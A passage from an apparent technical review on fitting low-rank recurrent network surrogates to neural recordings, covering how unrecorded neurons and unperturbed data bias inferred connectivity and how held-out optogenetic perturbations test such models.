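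Curvature also creates a risk inside the span. Beiran and colleagues show that in large networks made of several populations, each population's contribution to the recurrent feedback scales with its average gain, the slope of φ at its current activity. Suppose two equally large populations have overlaps of 1 and 0 in one network, and 0.5 and 0.5 in another. When activity is weak, all gains are close to 1, so both networks have a total feedback of about 0.5. A current strong enough to saturate the first population removes its contribution, which leaves 0 in the first network and 0.25 in the second. Ordinary trials would distinguish these networks only if they also drove the two populations to different gains.

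### How a fit fills in the free part

A fitted surrogate has a definite value for every entry of n, so the part that the data don't determine must come from something else. In a linear network, a small change in n alters the squared error only through the overlaps with m and the input vectors. The gradient with respect to n is therefore a combination of those vectors, and plain gradient descent never changes the part of n orthogonal to them. If m and I are already correct, n_⊥ keeps its random starting value exactly. A surrogate of the three-unit network that starts with n_3 = 0.7 keeps that value and predicts that driving unit 3 raises unit 1 to 3.4. If n_3 starts at −0.4, the prediction is 1.2.

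In practice, n_⊥ does change during the fit, because m and I change too and optimisers such as Adam rescale the step for each parameter separately, but the data do not constrain its value. Ger and Barak studied a related case, a linear rank-one network trained on one task, then on a second, then on the first again. Under plain gradient descent, quantities with no effect on the output, such as the length of the reading vector, returned exactly to their earlier values. This happens because training of this kind conserves a matrix built from the weights, so the initial weights determine which of the equivalent solutions the network reaches. When noise was added to the training targets, the matrix was no longer conserved, and the quantities with no effect on the output drifted while those that determine the output stayed almost the same.

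A penalty on the size of the weights sets the free part to zero instead. Kim and colleagues use such a penalty when they estimate n by regressing the changes in κ on the firing rates. With a very small penalty, this method would return network A whether the data came from A or B.

Zero is a reasonable default, but it can hide uncertainty about the response. Without the penalty, researchers can fit a surrogate from several random starting points and compare the predicted responses, and a wide spread indicates that the data do not determine the response. With the penalty, all the fits agree, although the data are no more informative. Kim and colleagues also give a Bayesian version of the regression that shows the uncertainty, because the variance of n stays at its prior value in directions that the activity never enters.

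Kim and colleagues tested the consequences on a rank-two network of 1,000 units in four cell types with different connectivity. The network's activity settles into one of four stable states. LINT recovered these states and the distribution of m, but the n vectors it fitted depended on the initial weights and training settings. Clustering the units by their fitted connectivity did not recover the four cell types. Silencing one true cell type left the original network with roughly two stable states, but silencing one of the groups found in the LINT fit did not.

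Kim and colleagues' own method, Connector, draws n at random around the regression estimate, and silencing one of its cell types did reproduce the change. But Connector recovered the connectivity when the amount of scatter in n was set to match the true network, and activity cannot determine that amount. They suggest that perturbation data could help determine it. The comparison also silenced whichever units each model had grouped together, so it tested the grouping as well as the predicted response.

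### Effective connectivity

Valente and colleagues were aware that n has a free part, and they defined an effective connectivity that leaves it out. For a rank-one network it is

$$J^{\text{eff}}_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\,m_i\,n_{\parallel j}$$

and at higher rank, each n vector loses whatever is orthogonal to the m vectors and input vectors. They used it in their four tests on networks of known rank, where they correlated both the raw and the effective connections of each surrogate with the true ones.

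| Task | Correlation of raw connectivity | Correlation of effective connectivity | R² of activity | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-making | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Working memory | 0.43 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 2 |
| Context-dependent decision-making | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 1 |
| Delayed match-to-sample | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.98 | 2 |

Valente and colleagues conclude that LINT recovers the relevant aspects of the connectivity. This is right for the first three tasks if "relevant" means relevant to the inputs used in fitting. A stimulating current adds its direction s to the input vectors, so the effective connectivity then includes the projection of n on s, which the fit did not determine. In the three-unit example, networks A and B have identical effective matrices, but their raw matrices have a correlation of only 0.34. Driving unit 3 makes the third column of J effective, which is where the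 two networks differ.

The surrogate for delayed match-to-sample matches activity best and effective connectivity worst. One possible reason is that activity in ordinary trials barely varies along some direction within the span, so the overlap with that direction is poorly determined. Another is the curvature of φ, because projecting n onto the span is exact only when φ is linear. Kim and colleagues found that a measure based on this projection could rate a surrogate with the right dynamics as less similar to the reference network than one with different dynamics. A measure that uses their penalised regression estimate instead, and also compares the distributions of m and the input weights, corrected this in the four systems they tried.

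What unperturbed activity leaves undetermined causes large errors in practice as well as in small examples. *Enhancing the causal predictive power in recurrent network models of neural dynamics* (Zhang, 2025) describes a 200-unit network trained on a delayed decision task, and "twins" trained to copy it unit by unit. The twins, which were high-dimensional models with no low-rank simplification, reproduced the ordinary activity and behaviour almost perfectly. However, their connectivity differed from the original's, and their activity diverged drastically from the original's under the same patterned stimulation. Stimulation aligned with a low-rank structure that all the networks shared had highly consistent effects.

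The linear theory predicts both outcomes, because the data determine how the network responds to activity inside the span but not outside it. Aligned stimulation is therefore a sensible choice for someone who needs a reliable prediction, but it is a lenient test of a surrogate because it avoids the directions in which the surrogate is most likely to be wrong.

### Noise in every direction

So far, all external input has arrived along a few vectors. Private noise in each neuron arrives in every direction. Mastrogiuseppe, Carmona and Machens (2025), in *Stochastic activity in low-rank recurrent neural networks*, worked out what such noise adds in linear networks. If the noise arrives along a single vector, n again affects the covariance of the activity only through its overlaps with that vector and with m. If every unit receives independent noise of equal strength, n appears in full. With J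 = mnᵀ, an m of length 1 and time measured in units of τ, the covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{2}\left[\mathbb{1} + \frac{n m^{\top} + m n^{\top}}{2-\lambda} + \frac{|n|^2\, m m^{\top}}{(2-\lambda)(1-\lambda)}\right]$$

where 𝟙 is the identity matrix. The middle term arises because a unit's private noise appears in its own activity and also, through n, in the activity of the units it influences. In network B, a chance rise in unit 3 soon raises unit 1, and the formula gives a correlation of 0.45 between them. In network A, the correlation is zero. Passive recording therefore distinguishes the two networks after all, once each unit has its own noise.

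This result limits the pessimistic argument and is consistent with simulations by Qian and colleagues, in which the connectivity vectors could be estimated reliably under such noise when every unit was recorded. Noise that spans only some dimensions determines the projection of n onto those dimensions alone. Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues give the intuitive reason that identifying which inputs the network responds to requires observing its responses to inputs from many directions.

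This information is easy to lose, though. The covariance between two different units is typically smaller than the variance of one unit by a factor of about N, so estimating it takes long simultaneous recordings or a low-rank model that pools evidence across many pairs. Averaging over trials removes the information entirely, so the trial-averaged monkey data that Valente and colleagues used contained none of it. Keeping only the directions of largest variance can also discard it, because the direction in which recurrent connections most suppress activity tends to lie closer to n than to m.

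The researcher must also know the covariance of the noise, because n appears multiplied by it in the general formula. If units 1 and 3 of network A shared a fluctuating input from elsewhere, their activity would be correlated even without a connection from unit 3, and a researcher who assumed independent noise when fitting the model could mistake A for B.

Strong low-rank connectivity may be hard to notice in ordinary activity. In *High-dimensional dynamics in low-dimensional networks*, Wan and Rosenbaum (2025) simulated a linear network whose connectivity was −10 times the outer product of a unit vector with itself, plus weak random connections. Noise in all directions produced high-dimensional activity, whose variance was more than 132 times smaller along that vector than along a random direction. This is because strong negative feedback cancels most of any input along the vector. Without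 the random connections, the steady response along it would be 1/(1 + 10), or one eleventh, of the input.

They found similar suppression of aligned inputs in a non-normal network without a large negative eigenvalue, although its activity was concentrated in one direction. Their analysis covers only small deviations from a stable state, in networks whose dominant connections are stronger than those of the usual low-rank surrogate. In the first network, a surrogate that kept only the directions with the most variance would omit the dominant mode and overestimate the response to stimulation along that mode by a factor of about eleven.

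## Surrogates fitted to part of a circuit

Most of the neurons that drive a recorded cortical neuron are missing from the recording, so a surrogate with one unit per recorded neuron has to reproduce their influence with its own connections. Even if the data determine every connection in such a surrogate, its mechanism may be wrong. This problem is separate from the one that arises with full recordings, where unperturbed activity may leave some connections undetermined. Qian and colleagues studied the effect of partial recording by fitting surrogates to a small share of the neurons in simulated networks whose connectivity they knew.

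### Two integrators

Their first experiment used two linear networks of 500 neurons that add up an input over time. The first was an approximate line attractor, with one eigenvalue at 0.999 and the rest at 0.2. The second was a feedforward chain whose eigenvalues were all zero. Each stage of the chain was a pattern across the whole population, so the chain could not be seen in individual neurons. Extra connections from every stage to the last kept the activity low-dimensional, as in the line attractor.

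Qian and colleagues fitted a latent linear dynamical system with five hidden variables to the activity of 25 neurons (5%) from each network, and also gave it the true input signal. Both fitted models reproduced the recorded activity very well. To classify the mechanism, Qian and colleagues used the "line attractor score" from earlier work on the hypothalamus, log₂(τ₁/τ₂), where τ₁ and τ₂ are the longest and second-longest time constants. In that earlier work, a score above 1 was treated as a sign of an approximate line attractor. Both models scored above 6, so the slowest mode lasted more than 64 times as long as the next. The chain's true score is 0, because all its time constants equal τ.

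A chain of five variables can hold a signal for only about 5τ, so a model this small needs an eigenvalue near 1 to produce a longer memory. Recording more neurons may not solve the problem. Researchers usually choose the smallest number of hidden variables that explains most of the variance, and Qian and colleagues found that this rule would select at most two for these integrators.

### The formula for the fitted connectivity

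In a second setting, independent noise of equal strength drives every neuron, and the surrogate's units have the same time constant as the reference network's. As the recording becomes infinitely long, the surrogate's connectivity approaches

$$\hat{A} = PBSP^{\top}\,(PSP^{\top}+\rho I)^{-1}$$

Here B is the connectivity matrix of the reference network, which has D neurons, and S is the covariance matrix of their activity. The d × D matrix P selects the d recorded neurons, so PSPᵀ is the covariance matrix of their activity. The penalty on large weights has strength ρ, I is the d × d identity matrix, and Â is the fitted d × d connectivity matrix.

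If the experimenter records every neuron, P is the identity matrix. With ρ at zero, S then cancels and Â equals B, so the fit is exactly right. To find the effect of missing neurons, split the matrices into observed (o) and hidden (h) parts. With ρ still at zero, the formula becomes

$$\hat{A} = B_{oo} + B_{oh}\,S_{ho}\,S_{oo}^{-1}$$

The first term contains the true connections among the recorded neurons. In the second, B_oh contains the connections from hidden to recorded neurons, and S_ho S_oo⁻¹ is the best linear prediction of hidden activity from recorded activity. The surrogate's connections among recorded neurons therefore also include any influence of the hidden neurons that is linearly predictable from recorded activity. This is omitted-variable bias, and a longer recording does not remove it, because the formula already assumes an infinite one.

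### The smallest case

Two units are enough to show the bias. Unit 2 drives unit 1 with weight b, there are no other connections, and the experimenter records only unit 1. Both true eigenvalues are zero. If the noise gives unit 2 a variance of 1, the covariance of the two units is b/2 and the variance of unit 1 is 1 + b²/2. With ρ at zero, the formula gives

$$\hat{A} = \frac{b\cdot b/2}{1+b^2/2} = \frac{b^2}{2+b^2}$$

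For b = 4 this is 16/18, or about 0.89, and the surrogate's time constant is 9τ instead of τ. A brief push to unit 1 therefore takes nine times as long to fade in the surrogate as in the circuit.

| Time since the push | Effect remaining in the reference network | Surrogate's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| τ | 37% | 89% |
| 3τ | 5% | 72% |
| 9τ | 0.01% | 37% |

When unit 1 is active in ordinary recordings, unit 2 is usually active too, and on average unit 2's drive replaces 8/9 of what unit 1 loses through the leak. A surrogate that treats unit 1 as nearly self-sustaining therefore accurately predicts the next moment of ordinary activity. But a push raises unit 1 without raising unit 2, so the extra activity leaks away at the normal rate. Some surrogates of monkey motor cortex have failed in the same way, predicting too slow a recovery from stimulation.

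In this small example, a careful researcher could find the error without a perturbation. The surrogate has the right variance and short-term changes, but it gives a correlation of 0.80 between unit 1's activity at one moment and its activity 2τ later, while the true value is 0.38. It is less clear that such checks work in larger circuits. Qian and colleagues also tried delay embeddings, which use activity at several earlier times to make up for missing variables, but these did not appear to distinguish the two integrators.

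The error also grows with the length of the hidden circuit. If the experimenter records only the last unit of a chain of D units with weights of 1, the covariances that Qian and colleagues derived imply a fitted time constant of about 2√(D/π) τ. This is 11τ for 100 units and 36τ for 1,000, although a push to the last unit always fades with time constant τ. If the experimenter records the last d units of a very long chain, the fitted matrix has all the correct connections plus a false one, through which the earliest recorded unit, which receives the hidden drive, excites itself with a weight of 1.

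### Symmetric networks

Unrecorded neurons do not always create false attractors. Qian and colleagues proved that if B is normal (its eigenvectors are orthogonal), the real parts of the fitted eigenvalues stay between the smallest and largest true ones. A normal network without slow modes therefore cannot produce a surrogate with slow modes. If B is symmetric, the second-largest fitted eigenvalue also cannot exceed the second-largest true one. The surrogate of a symmetric line attractor therefore keeps its single slow mode, even when only 5% of the neurons are recorded, as long as the mode is spread across the population and its eigenvalue is close enough to 1. The proofs assume an infinite recording and a vanishing penalty, but simulations with finite recordings gave similar results.

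A surrogate can have the right type of mechanism and still mispredict a perturbation. Suppose a symmetric network has one eigenvalue of 0.999 and all others are zero, and the recorded 5% of neurons carry 5% of the slow mode's squared length. The formula then gives a leading eigenvalue of about 0.98 and a time constant of 51τ instead of the true 1,000τ.

Now suppose the experimenter stimulates only the recorded neurons, in the pattern they show when the slow mode is active. Most of this stimulus lies outside the slow mode, because the other 95% of the neurons are not stimulated. In the recorded neurons, 95% of the effect fades with time constant τ and the remaining 5% with a time constant of about 1,000τ. In the surrogate, the whole effect fades with a time constant of 51τ. After 10τ, about 5% of the effect remains in the reference network, but the surrogate predicts 82%. The surrogate correctly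 predicts the total effect over time, since 0.95 × τ + 0.05 × 1,000τ is about 51τ.

### False attractors from low-rank networks

Low-rank networks usually have different vectors for reading and writing activity, which makes their connectivity non-normal. In the simplest example, B = mnᵀ, where m and n are orthogonal and both have squared length γ². Activity along n drives activity along m, which drives nothing, so every eigenvalue is zero. This is the two-unit circuit with each unit replaced by a pattern across the population and the weight b replaced by γ².

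A random sample of neurons captures part of both patterns. If the entries of m and n are uncorrelated within the sample, the formula gives the following time constants for a network of 500 neurons with γ² = 50, one of the strengths that Qian and colleagues simulated.

| Share of neurons recorded | Longest time constant in the surrogate |
|---|---|
| 5% | 24τ |
| 20% | 8.7τ |
| 50% | 3.0τ |
| 90% | 1.2τ |
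| 100% | τ |

Qian and colleagues showed that, at rank r, r of the fitted eigenvalues approach 1 as the connections get stronger. The surrogate then seems to have an r-dimensional surface of persistent states, although the reference network has none. In simulations with finite recordings and weak noise, only r − 1 eigenvalues came close to 1. Recording 5% of the neurons therefore made a rank-two network look like a line attractor and a rank-three network look like a plane attractor. The surrogates still reproduced the recorded activity almost perfectly.

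Restricting the surrogate to the correct rank would not have removed the bias. In the limit of a long recording, the rank of Â never exceeds that of B, so the biased solution already satisfies the restriction. The restriction can make an estimate less noisy, but it does not distinguish a recorded neuron that sustains its own activity from one that receives it from a hidden neuron.

### Limit cycles and other fitting methods

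The linear fits never produced an eigenvalue above 1, because their activity would then have grown without limit. In networks with a hyperbolic tangent, the firing rates level off, so the fitted eigenvalues can exceed 1 without unbounded growth. When they do, the state of rest becomes unstable, and the surrogate may settle into a limit cycle, an oscillation that continues indefinitely without input.

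Qian and colleagues tested this with a noise-driven rank-two network whose non-zero eigenvalues had a real part of 0.5, so its own oscillations died out. They fitted surrogates to 5% or 10% of its neurons using penalised regression, backpropagation through time, and the established algorithms FORCE and CORNN. All four methods produced the wrong attractor structure, typically limit cycles. In other simulations, surrogates of rank-three networks had false stable states or lacked some of the true ones.

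After a perturbation, the reference network returns to rest, whereas a surrogate with a false limit cycle continues to oscillate, with a lasting shift in timing.

To represent the missing neurons, Qian and colleagues added 200 hidden units to a surrogate of 50 recorded neurons and trained it with backpropagation through time, but it still overestimated the eigenvalues. The hidden units allow the surrogate to represent the correct mechanism, but the loss depends only on recorded activity, so a self-exciting mechanism that fits equally well has the same loss.

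*Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley* (2026) reports a related problem in the Hodgkin–Huxley model of a single neuron, where the hidden variables describe the opening of ion channels. Models trained only on injected current and voltage became much more accurate when they had three hidden dimensions. With more dimensions, they recovered the channel variables better under new stimulation protocols. But recovering these variables did not show that the models had the right dynamics.

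Qian and colleagues describe their simulations as proofs of concept and make no claim about how often these errors occur. They simulated strongly non-normal networks, and nobody knows how closely most recorded circuits resemble such networks. A long time constant in a surrogate fitted to a partly recorded circuit is therefore weak evidence for an attractor, though the circuit may still have one.

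### Good fits from 1% of the neurons

Valente and colleagues reported a more encouraging result for LINT. They trained a full-rank network on context-dependent decision-making, then fitted both a rank-one and an unrestricted surrogate to random subsets of its units. The unrestricted surrogate fitted slightly better when every unit was included, but the rank-one surrogate was more robust with fewer units and still reproduced the activity well when only 1% of them remained. Low-rank surrogates had a similar advantage on delayed match-to-sample.

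This does not contradict Qian and colleagues, because Valente and colleagues scored these surrogates on how well they reproduced activity, and the false line attractors also reproduced activity well. The trained network was also a favourable case, because its main recurrent signal accumulates evidence, which a rank-one loop can do, and because the surrogates received the true inputs.

A surrogate with the right kind of loop will still exaggerate the influence of each recorded unit. The feedback strength λ = (1/N) Σ m_i n_i adds up contributions from all units, so a surrogate with 1% of the units must make the average contribution 100 times larger to reach the same λ. Stimulating one recorded unit will then change the feedback about 100 times too much. Silencing all the recorded units would stop the loop in the surrogate but remove only about 1% of the feedback in the original network. A researcher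 who knows what share of the circuit is missing could rescale the predictions, but only if the missing neurons resemble the recorded ones.

Sampling error is also a problem. *Latent computing by biological neural networks* (Dinc, Blanco-Pozo and colleagues, 2025) analyses how accurately a subset of neurons reveals the latent variable's growth rate in a simple network with one latent variable and two stable states. When the subset is a small part of the network, the error is proportional to the latent timescale divided by the square root of the number of recorded neurons. If the latent timescale is ten times longer, the same accuracy therefore requires recording 100 times as many neurons.

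This scaling follows from the overlap formula. If the products m_i n_i vary between neurons with a standard deviation of 1, estimating their mean, λ, from 100 neurons gives a standard error of 0.1. That is precise enough to distinguish 0.5 from 0.9 but far too imprecise to distinguish 0.98 from 0.99, which correspond to time constants of 50τ and 100τ. Lowering the standard error to 0.01 would take 10,000 neurons. Dinc and colleagues conclude that predicting activity over seconds may require recordings from millions of neurons, whereas a few thousand may be enough to read out what a population represents at one moment.

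### Unobserved inputs

The hidden unit in the two-unit example could also be in another brain area. A slowly varying input from outside the recorded area biases the surrogate in the same way as a missing local neuron, because the surrogate's recurrent connections are fitted to produce slowness that came from the input. Qian and colleagues avoided this problem by using inputs that were either fully known or pure noise. They warn that conclusions about attractors are even less secure when researchers do not know how a circuit's inputs vary over time.

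If researchers have measured the input, they can include it in the fit. *BRAID* (2025) describes a nonlinear model that separates a circuit's own dynamics from the effects of measured inputs. In three simulations, its eigenvalues were closer to the true ones than those of a nonlinear model without inputs or linear models with inputs. A fit can therefore go wrong either by leaving out inputs or by using a linear model for nonlinear dynamics.

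*Intrinsic dynamic shapes responses to external stimulation in the human brain* finds a similar effect in recordings from electrodes inside the brains of people watching films. Its model predicts each channel from the recent activity of all channels and from external events such as scene cuts, sounds and eye movements. Leaving out the external events produced spurious recurrent connections. However, researchers can list the events in a film much more easily than they can record the signals one cortical area receives from all the others.

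### Residual dynamics

Researchers can partly remove the effect of an unrecorded input by averaging the activity over all trials of the same condition and subtracting this average from each trial. An input that is identical on every trial cancels out, at least when deviations from the average are small enough for a linear approximation. The remaining fluctuations, called residuals, act as small natural perturbations, and the rate at which they fade indicates how the circuit responds when pushed off its average path.

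Researchers applied this method to the prefrontal cortex of monkeys making decisions about moving dots and found that the residuals faded throughout the trial. The average activity rotated strongly around the time of the eye movement, but the residuals suggested that inputs from other areas drove this rotation.

The method cannot remove an input that varies from trial to trial, and it gives misleading results when this variation is itself slow. Suppose the recorded area retains a fraction a of its activity from one time step to the next, and receives an input that retains a fraction c. Regressing each residual on the previous one then gives

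$$\hat{a} = \frac{a+c}{1+ac}$$

With a = 0.5 and c = 0.8, the estimate is 0.93, which implies a time constant of 13.5 steps. This is much longer than the time constant of the area's own fluctuations (1.4 steps) or that of its input (4.5 steps). Exchanging a and c leaves the estimate unchanged, so this regression cannot show whether the slowness comes from the recorded area or from the area that drives it.

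Missing neurons within the area cause the same problem, because their fluctuations also differ between trials. The two-unit example consists entirely of such fluctuations, so subtracting the average would not change its result. The method also needs many repetitions of each condition and simultaneous recordings.

### Wiring and stimulation as remedies

Two other remedies add information to the fit that ordinary activity does not contain. One is a map of which neurons connect to which. Lueckmann and colleagues tested this in their simulated zebrafish by pushing the activity of the fitted models into saturation and following its return. Their best model without wiring information oscillated when it should not have and relaxed at the wrong speed. It had attributed the activity of one group of neurons to recurrence within the group, but the drive came from another group. The model fitted with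 wiring information closely followed the true return. Researchers seldom have such a map for the neurons they record in a mammal's cortex, and even less often for the neurons they do not record.

The other remedy is to include stimulation in the fitting data. In the two-unit example, ordinary activity fades slowly, but the effect of a push to unit 1 fades with time constant τ. No surrogate with a single linear unit can reproduce both, so a surrogate fitted to the combined data would need a hidden source of drive.

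*Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Nonlinear Interventional State Space Models* (Tolle, Balsells-Rodas and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which this approach is guaranteed to succeed. In the paper's model, a few hidden variables evolve according to a nonlinear rule and generate the recorded activity. A stimulus that reaches one of these variables overrides the influence of the past on it. The paper proves that sufficient data then determine the hidden variables and their dynamics, except for the order, scale and zero point of the variables. The main condition on the experiment is that, for every pair of hidden variables, some stimulus reaches one and not the other.

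The method was tested on three simulated decision circuits whose ordinary activity can be indistinguishable: a point attractor, a line attractor and a system with two stable states. Each had two hidden variables and ten recorded signals, and the fitting data were 40 trials of 20 seconds with frequent stimulation. The nonlinear model recovered the dynamics of all three circuits. A linear model recovered the first two but merged the third's two stable states into one. Stimulation data therefore do not help if the model cannot represent the true mechanism.

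But the theorem does not cover most cases of missing neurons. It requires the noise-free recorded signals at each moment to determine all the hidden variables. Ten signals can do this for two variables, but the activity of unit 1 in the two-unit example does not determine the state of unit 2. The theorem also assumes that stimulation replaces a variable's normal inputs, whereas a pulse of light or current usually adds to them. Finally, a surrogate fitted this way can be evaluated only with a new-pattern test.

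## Choosing perturbations and holding some out

Stimulation data can improve the fit of a surrogate, but researchers can't then use the same data to test the surrogate. They have to decide how to perturb the reference system and which results to keep out of the fit.

### Kinds of perturbation

In a rank-one surrogate, a perturbed unit affects the others only through the feedback term (1/N) Σ n_j φ(x_j). Silencing unit i removes n_i φ(x_i)/N from this term, so silencing measures the unit's influence in ordinary operation and gives no information about a unit that is already quiet.

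An added input, such as light that excites one class of cells across an area, pushes many units at once. The feedback then changes with the sum of those units' entries in n, and positive and negative entries cancel. Suppose half of 1,000 units have n = 1 and the other half have n = −1. A small, equal push to all units from rest leaves the feedback unchanged, while a push to only the positive half changes it strongly. A surrogate could therefore have every entry of n wrong and still pass a test that uses broad stimulation, as long as their sum was right.

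Stimulating chosen units avoids much of this cancellation. Two-photon holographic optogenetics shapes laser light to fall on selected neurons, and researchers can image the rest of the population at the same time. Stimulating a different group of neurons gives a measurement of a different sum of n entries.

A displacement moves the whole network state by a set amount along a chosen direction, such as m, after which the state evolves freely. This is the most direct test for a line attractor. It takes one line of code in a trained network but is much harder in a brain, because most directions require some neurons to fire more and others less, and holographic excitation can only make neurons fire more.

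Any added input also has an unknown strength. García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, illustrate this with simulated systems whose state x drifts at the rate

$$-(ax^3 - cx - d) + bu$$

where u is the input and b its gain. When u is zero, b has no effect, so two systems that differ only in b produce the same unperturbed activity. A recording that happens to visit unusual states does not solve the problem. García Alanis and colleagues trained neural networks on 60 such systems and adapted them to 20 new ones using a few measurements each. Training data that included inputs gave a 1.94-fold lower error in the predicted drift under input than data that only covered the states between the system's two resting points.

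An unperturbed-only test with stimulation therefore needs a value for the gain from another source, such as a separate measurement of how strongly the light drives the cells. Silencing suits unperturbed-only tests better, because the gain of the light makes no difference once a neuron is completely silent.

### Perturbations inside and outside ordinary activity

*Navigating the Neural Space in Search of the Neural Code* (Jazayeri and Afraz, 2017) defines a population's intrinsic manifold as the set of activity patterns it shows during a task. If the activity of two neurons always rises and falls together, raising both by the same amount keeps the population on the manifold, while raising only one takes it off. The paper recommends on-manifold perturbations for finding out which patterns control behaviour. It compares a circuit to a clock, which is easier to understand by turning whole cogwheels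 than by moving individual atoms.

Perturbations on and off the manifold are both useful for testing a surrogate. A failure on the manifold is serious because the fitting data cover that region. Off-manifold perturbations are a harder test, but a failure there may only mean that the fitting data did not determine the response.

Jazayeri and Afraz point out that in a brain, a perturbation can be on-manifold for the stimulated neurons but off-manifold for the whole circuit, because it breaks their usual relation to the neurons that were not stimulated. A perturbation can also follow a natural direction but be too large. With a hyperbolic tangent activation function, a unit's gain is 0.42 at an input of 1 but only 0.01 at an input of 3, so a strong perturbation may saturate units that ordinary activity never saturates.

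### Random assignment

Jazayeri and Afraz stress that causal inference from perturbations depends on randomisation, which means setting the perturbed variable independently of everything else. Suppose activity has a mean of zero and on average keeps half its value from one time step to the next. If the equipment stimulates only when activity reaches 2, the next value will average 1 even if the stimulus does nothing. Comparing this with the average unstimulated trial gives a false effect of 1. Random assignment prevents this error because stimulated and unstimulated trials then start from the same mix of states.

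The starting state matters in practice. Bryan, Schwock and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Basis Function Models for Closed-Loop Neural Stimulation*, found that the response of monkey cortex to a light pulse depended on its activity just before the pulse. Trial order also matters, because if an experimenter finishes all the trials of one pattern before starting the next, any slow drift in the animal or the recording will look like a difference between patterns.

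Randomising the stimulus supports causal claims only about the effects of that stimulus. If stimulating neuron A raises activity in B and then in C, the experiment shows that A influences both, but not that B drives C. If a surrogate contains a strong connection from B to C, testing that connection requires perturbing B.

### What to hold out

| Held out | What a good prediction shows | How information can leak from the fitting data |
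|---|---|---|
| Trials of a fitted stimulus | The fit is not just to noise | Neighbouring trials share slow changes in activity |
| Timings | The surrogate captures how the response depends on the current state | Fitted trials include almost the same moments |
| Strengths | It captures thresholds and saturation | Fitted strengths lie on either side |
| Patterns | It combines the effects of different units correctly | Fitted patterns contain the same units |
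| Sites | It predicts the influence of places never stimulated | A neighbouring site evokes nearly the same response |
| A whole kind of perturbation | Its connectivity supports predictions beyond one technique | Researchers adjust the surrogate after seeing the results |

Held-out trials are the weakest of these tests. In the 40 monkey sessions that Bryan and colleagues analysed, the two stimulation sites stayed fixed throughout each session. They fitted their model to early trials and tested it on later ones, which guards against drift and suits their aim of controlling stimulation in real time. But a model can pass such a test by reproducing the typical response at those two sites, without capturing how the neurons are connected.

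Whether holding out whole sessions is a stricter test depends on what the model receives from the new session. In *Robust Neural Stimulation Response Modeling Through Meta-Learning and Pretraining*, Bryan, Muir and colleagues (2026) trained a model on several of these sessions and then adapted it to others, in which the sites and the intervals between pulses could differ. With 1,000 calibration trials from the new session, 1 of 40 sessions had an R² below 0.05, compared with 16 for models trained on a single session. The calibration trials came from the new sites, so the result shows that the model learns new sites quickly, but not that it can predict responses at sites it has no data from.

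Models trained in several stages raise a similar problem. García Alanis and colleagues count an input as held out if they did not use it to calibrate the model to the new system, even when it appeared in earlier training on other systems. They also tested one pulse slightly stronger than any in the earlier training, and claim only that the model extrapolates locally.

Leakage between patterns is easy to miss. Suppose the fitting data contain the responses to stimulating units 1 and 2 together, 3 and 4 together, and 1 and 3 together, and the held-out pattern is 2 and 4. If the responses add linearly, the researcher can predict the held-out response without a surrogate by adding the first two responses and subtracting the third, so a good score on this pattern is no evidence that the surrogate has captured the recurrent connectivity. The best weighted sum of fitted responses is therefore a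 useful baseline for any test on new patterns.

Fitting and testing on different types of pattern can reduce this overlap. *Learning Biophysical Models of Large-Scale Multineuronal Data to Enable Precise Neurostimulation* (2026) describes models of single retinal cells that were fitted only to stimulation through one electrode at a time. Their mean accuracy in predicting whether a cell would respond to stimulation through several electrodes at once was 0.906, compared with 0.859 for a neural network trained on multi-electrode responses from other cells. These were not models of a recurrent circuit, but the same split would suit a surrogate, which could be fitted to stimulation of single neurons and tested on stimulation of groups.

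Tests on new sites are rarer. Tolle and colleagues developed a method that uses stimulation to identify hidden variables, and applied it to recordings from a monkey's prefrontal cortex and from electrodes in the brain of one person with epilepsy. The monkey data had 12 stimulation sites, and the test trials came from those same sites. On these data, their nonlinear model forecast better than a linear one, with the largest advantage on stimulated trials. Nejatbakhsh and Wang (2025) introduced the linear model in *Identifying Neural Dynamics Using Interventional State Space Models* and found that it outperformed ordinary state-space models on stimulation data from mice and macaques.

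The human data covered 99 recording channels, 50 stimulation sites and 423 trials, and Tolle and colleagues withheld all 10 trials from one site. The model could not represent stimulation at a site it was not fitted to, so they added a small network that computes each site's effect from its coordinates. The predicted and recorded responses for the withheld site correlated at 0.71, compared with 0.37 for the linear model. But the nearest fitted site was only 3.5 millimetres away, and they describe the result as a proof of concept for interpolating between sites. The recorded response for that neighbouring site would be a natural baseline.

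### Photostimulation in mouse motor cortex

*Active learning of neural population dynamics using two-photon holographic optogenetics* (Wagenmaker, Mi and colleagues, 2024) combined a low-rank model with a method for choosing which neurons to stimulate. It used four datasets from mouse motor cortex, each covering 500 to 700 neurons in a field of view one millimetre square, imaged 20 times a second for about 25 minutes. The experimenters drew 100 random groups of 10 to 20 neurons and stimulated each group about 20 times. Each trial had 150 milliseconds of stimulation and a further 600 milliseconds of recording.

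Their model predicts the next activity of all neurons from the last k time steps:

$$x_{t+1} = \sum_{s=0}^{k-1}\big(A_s x_{t-s} + B_s u_{t-s}\big) + v$$

Here x is the activity, u is the light delivered to each neuron, and v is a constant baseline. Each A_s and B_s is the sum of a diagonal matrix and a low-rank matrix. The diagonal part of A_s captures how each neuron's activity persists, much like the leak in the rate equation, and the diagonal part of B_s captures each neuron's direct response to the light. The low-rank parts capture all coupling between neurons. For 663 neurons and k = 4, matrices of rank 35 need about 377,000 parameters, compared with 3.5 million for unrestricted ones.

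Wagenmaker and colleagues fitted a linear surrogate to stimulation data, so their experiment is a new-pattern test. They gave each model 200 milliseconds of activity and the full sequence of light pulses, then had it predict the next 3.3 seconds. The rank-35 model was almost indistinguishable from the full-rank one, and both predicted better than a gated recurrent unit network, a common type of nonlinear recurrent network. This is weak evidence that the circuit is linear, because Wagenmaker and colleagues suspect the nonlinear network may have needed better tuning.

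This comparison held out 5 of the 100 patterns and tested on 3.5-second windows around each trial of those patterns. Each window spans four or five stimulations, only one of which has to use a held-out pattern. Most of the stimulation in the test therefore used patterns that could have appeared in the fitting data.

The held-out patterns also share neurons with the fitted ones. If each group has 15 neurons drawn independently from 600, about 91% of the neurons in a held-out group belong to at least one of the 95 fitted groups. The model can learn from those groups how strongly each of these neurons responds to light aimed at it, which is enough to predict the direct responses. The separate score that Wagenmaker and colleagues give for indirect responses is therefore more informative.

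### The causal connectivity matrix

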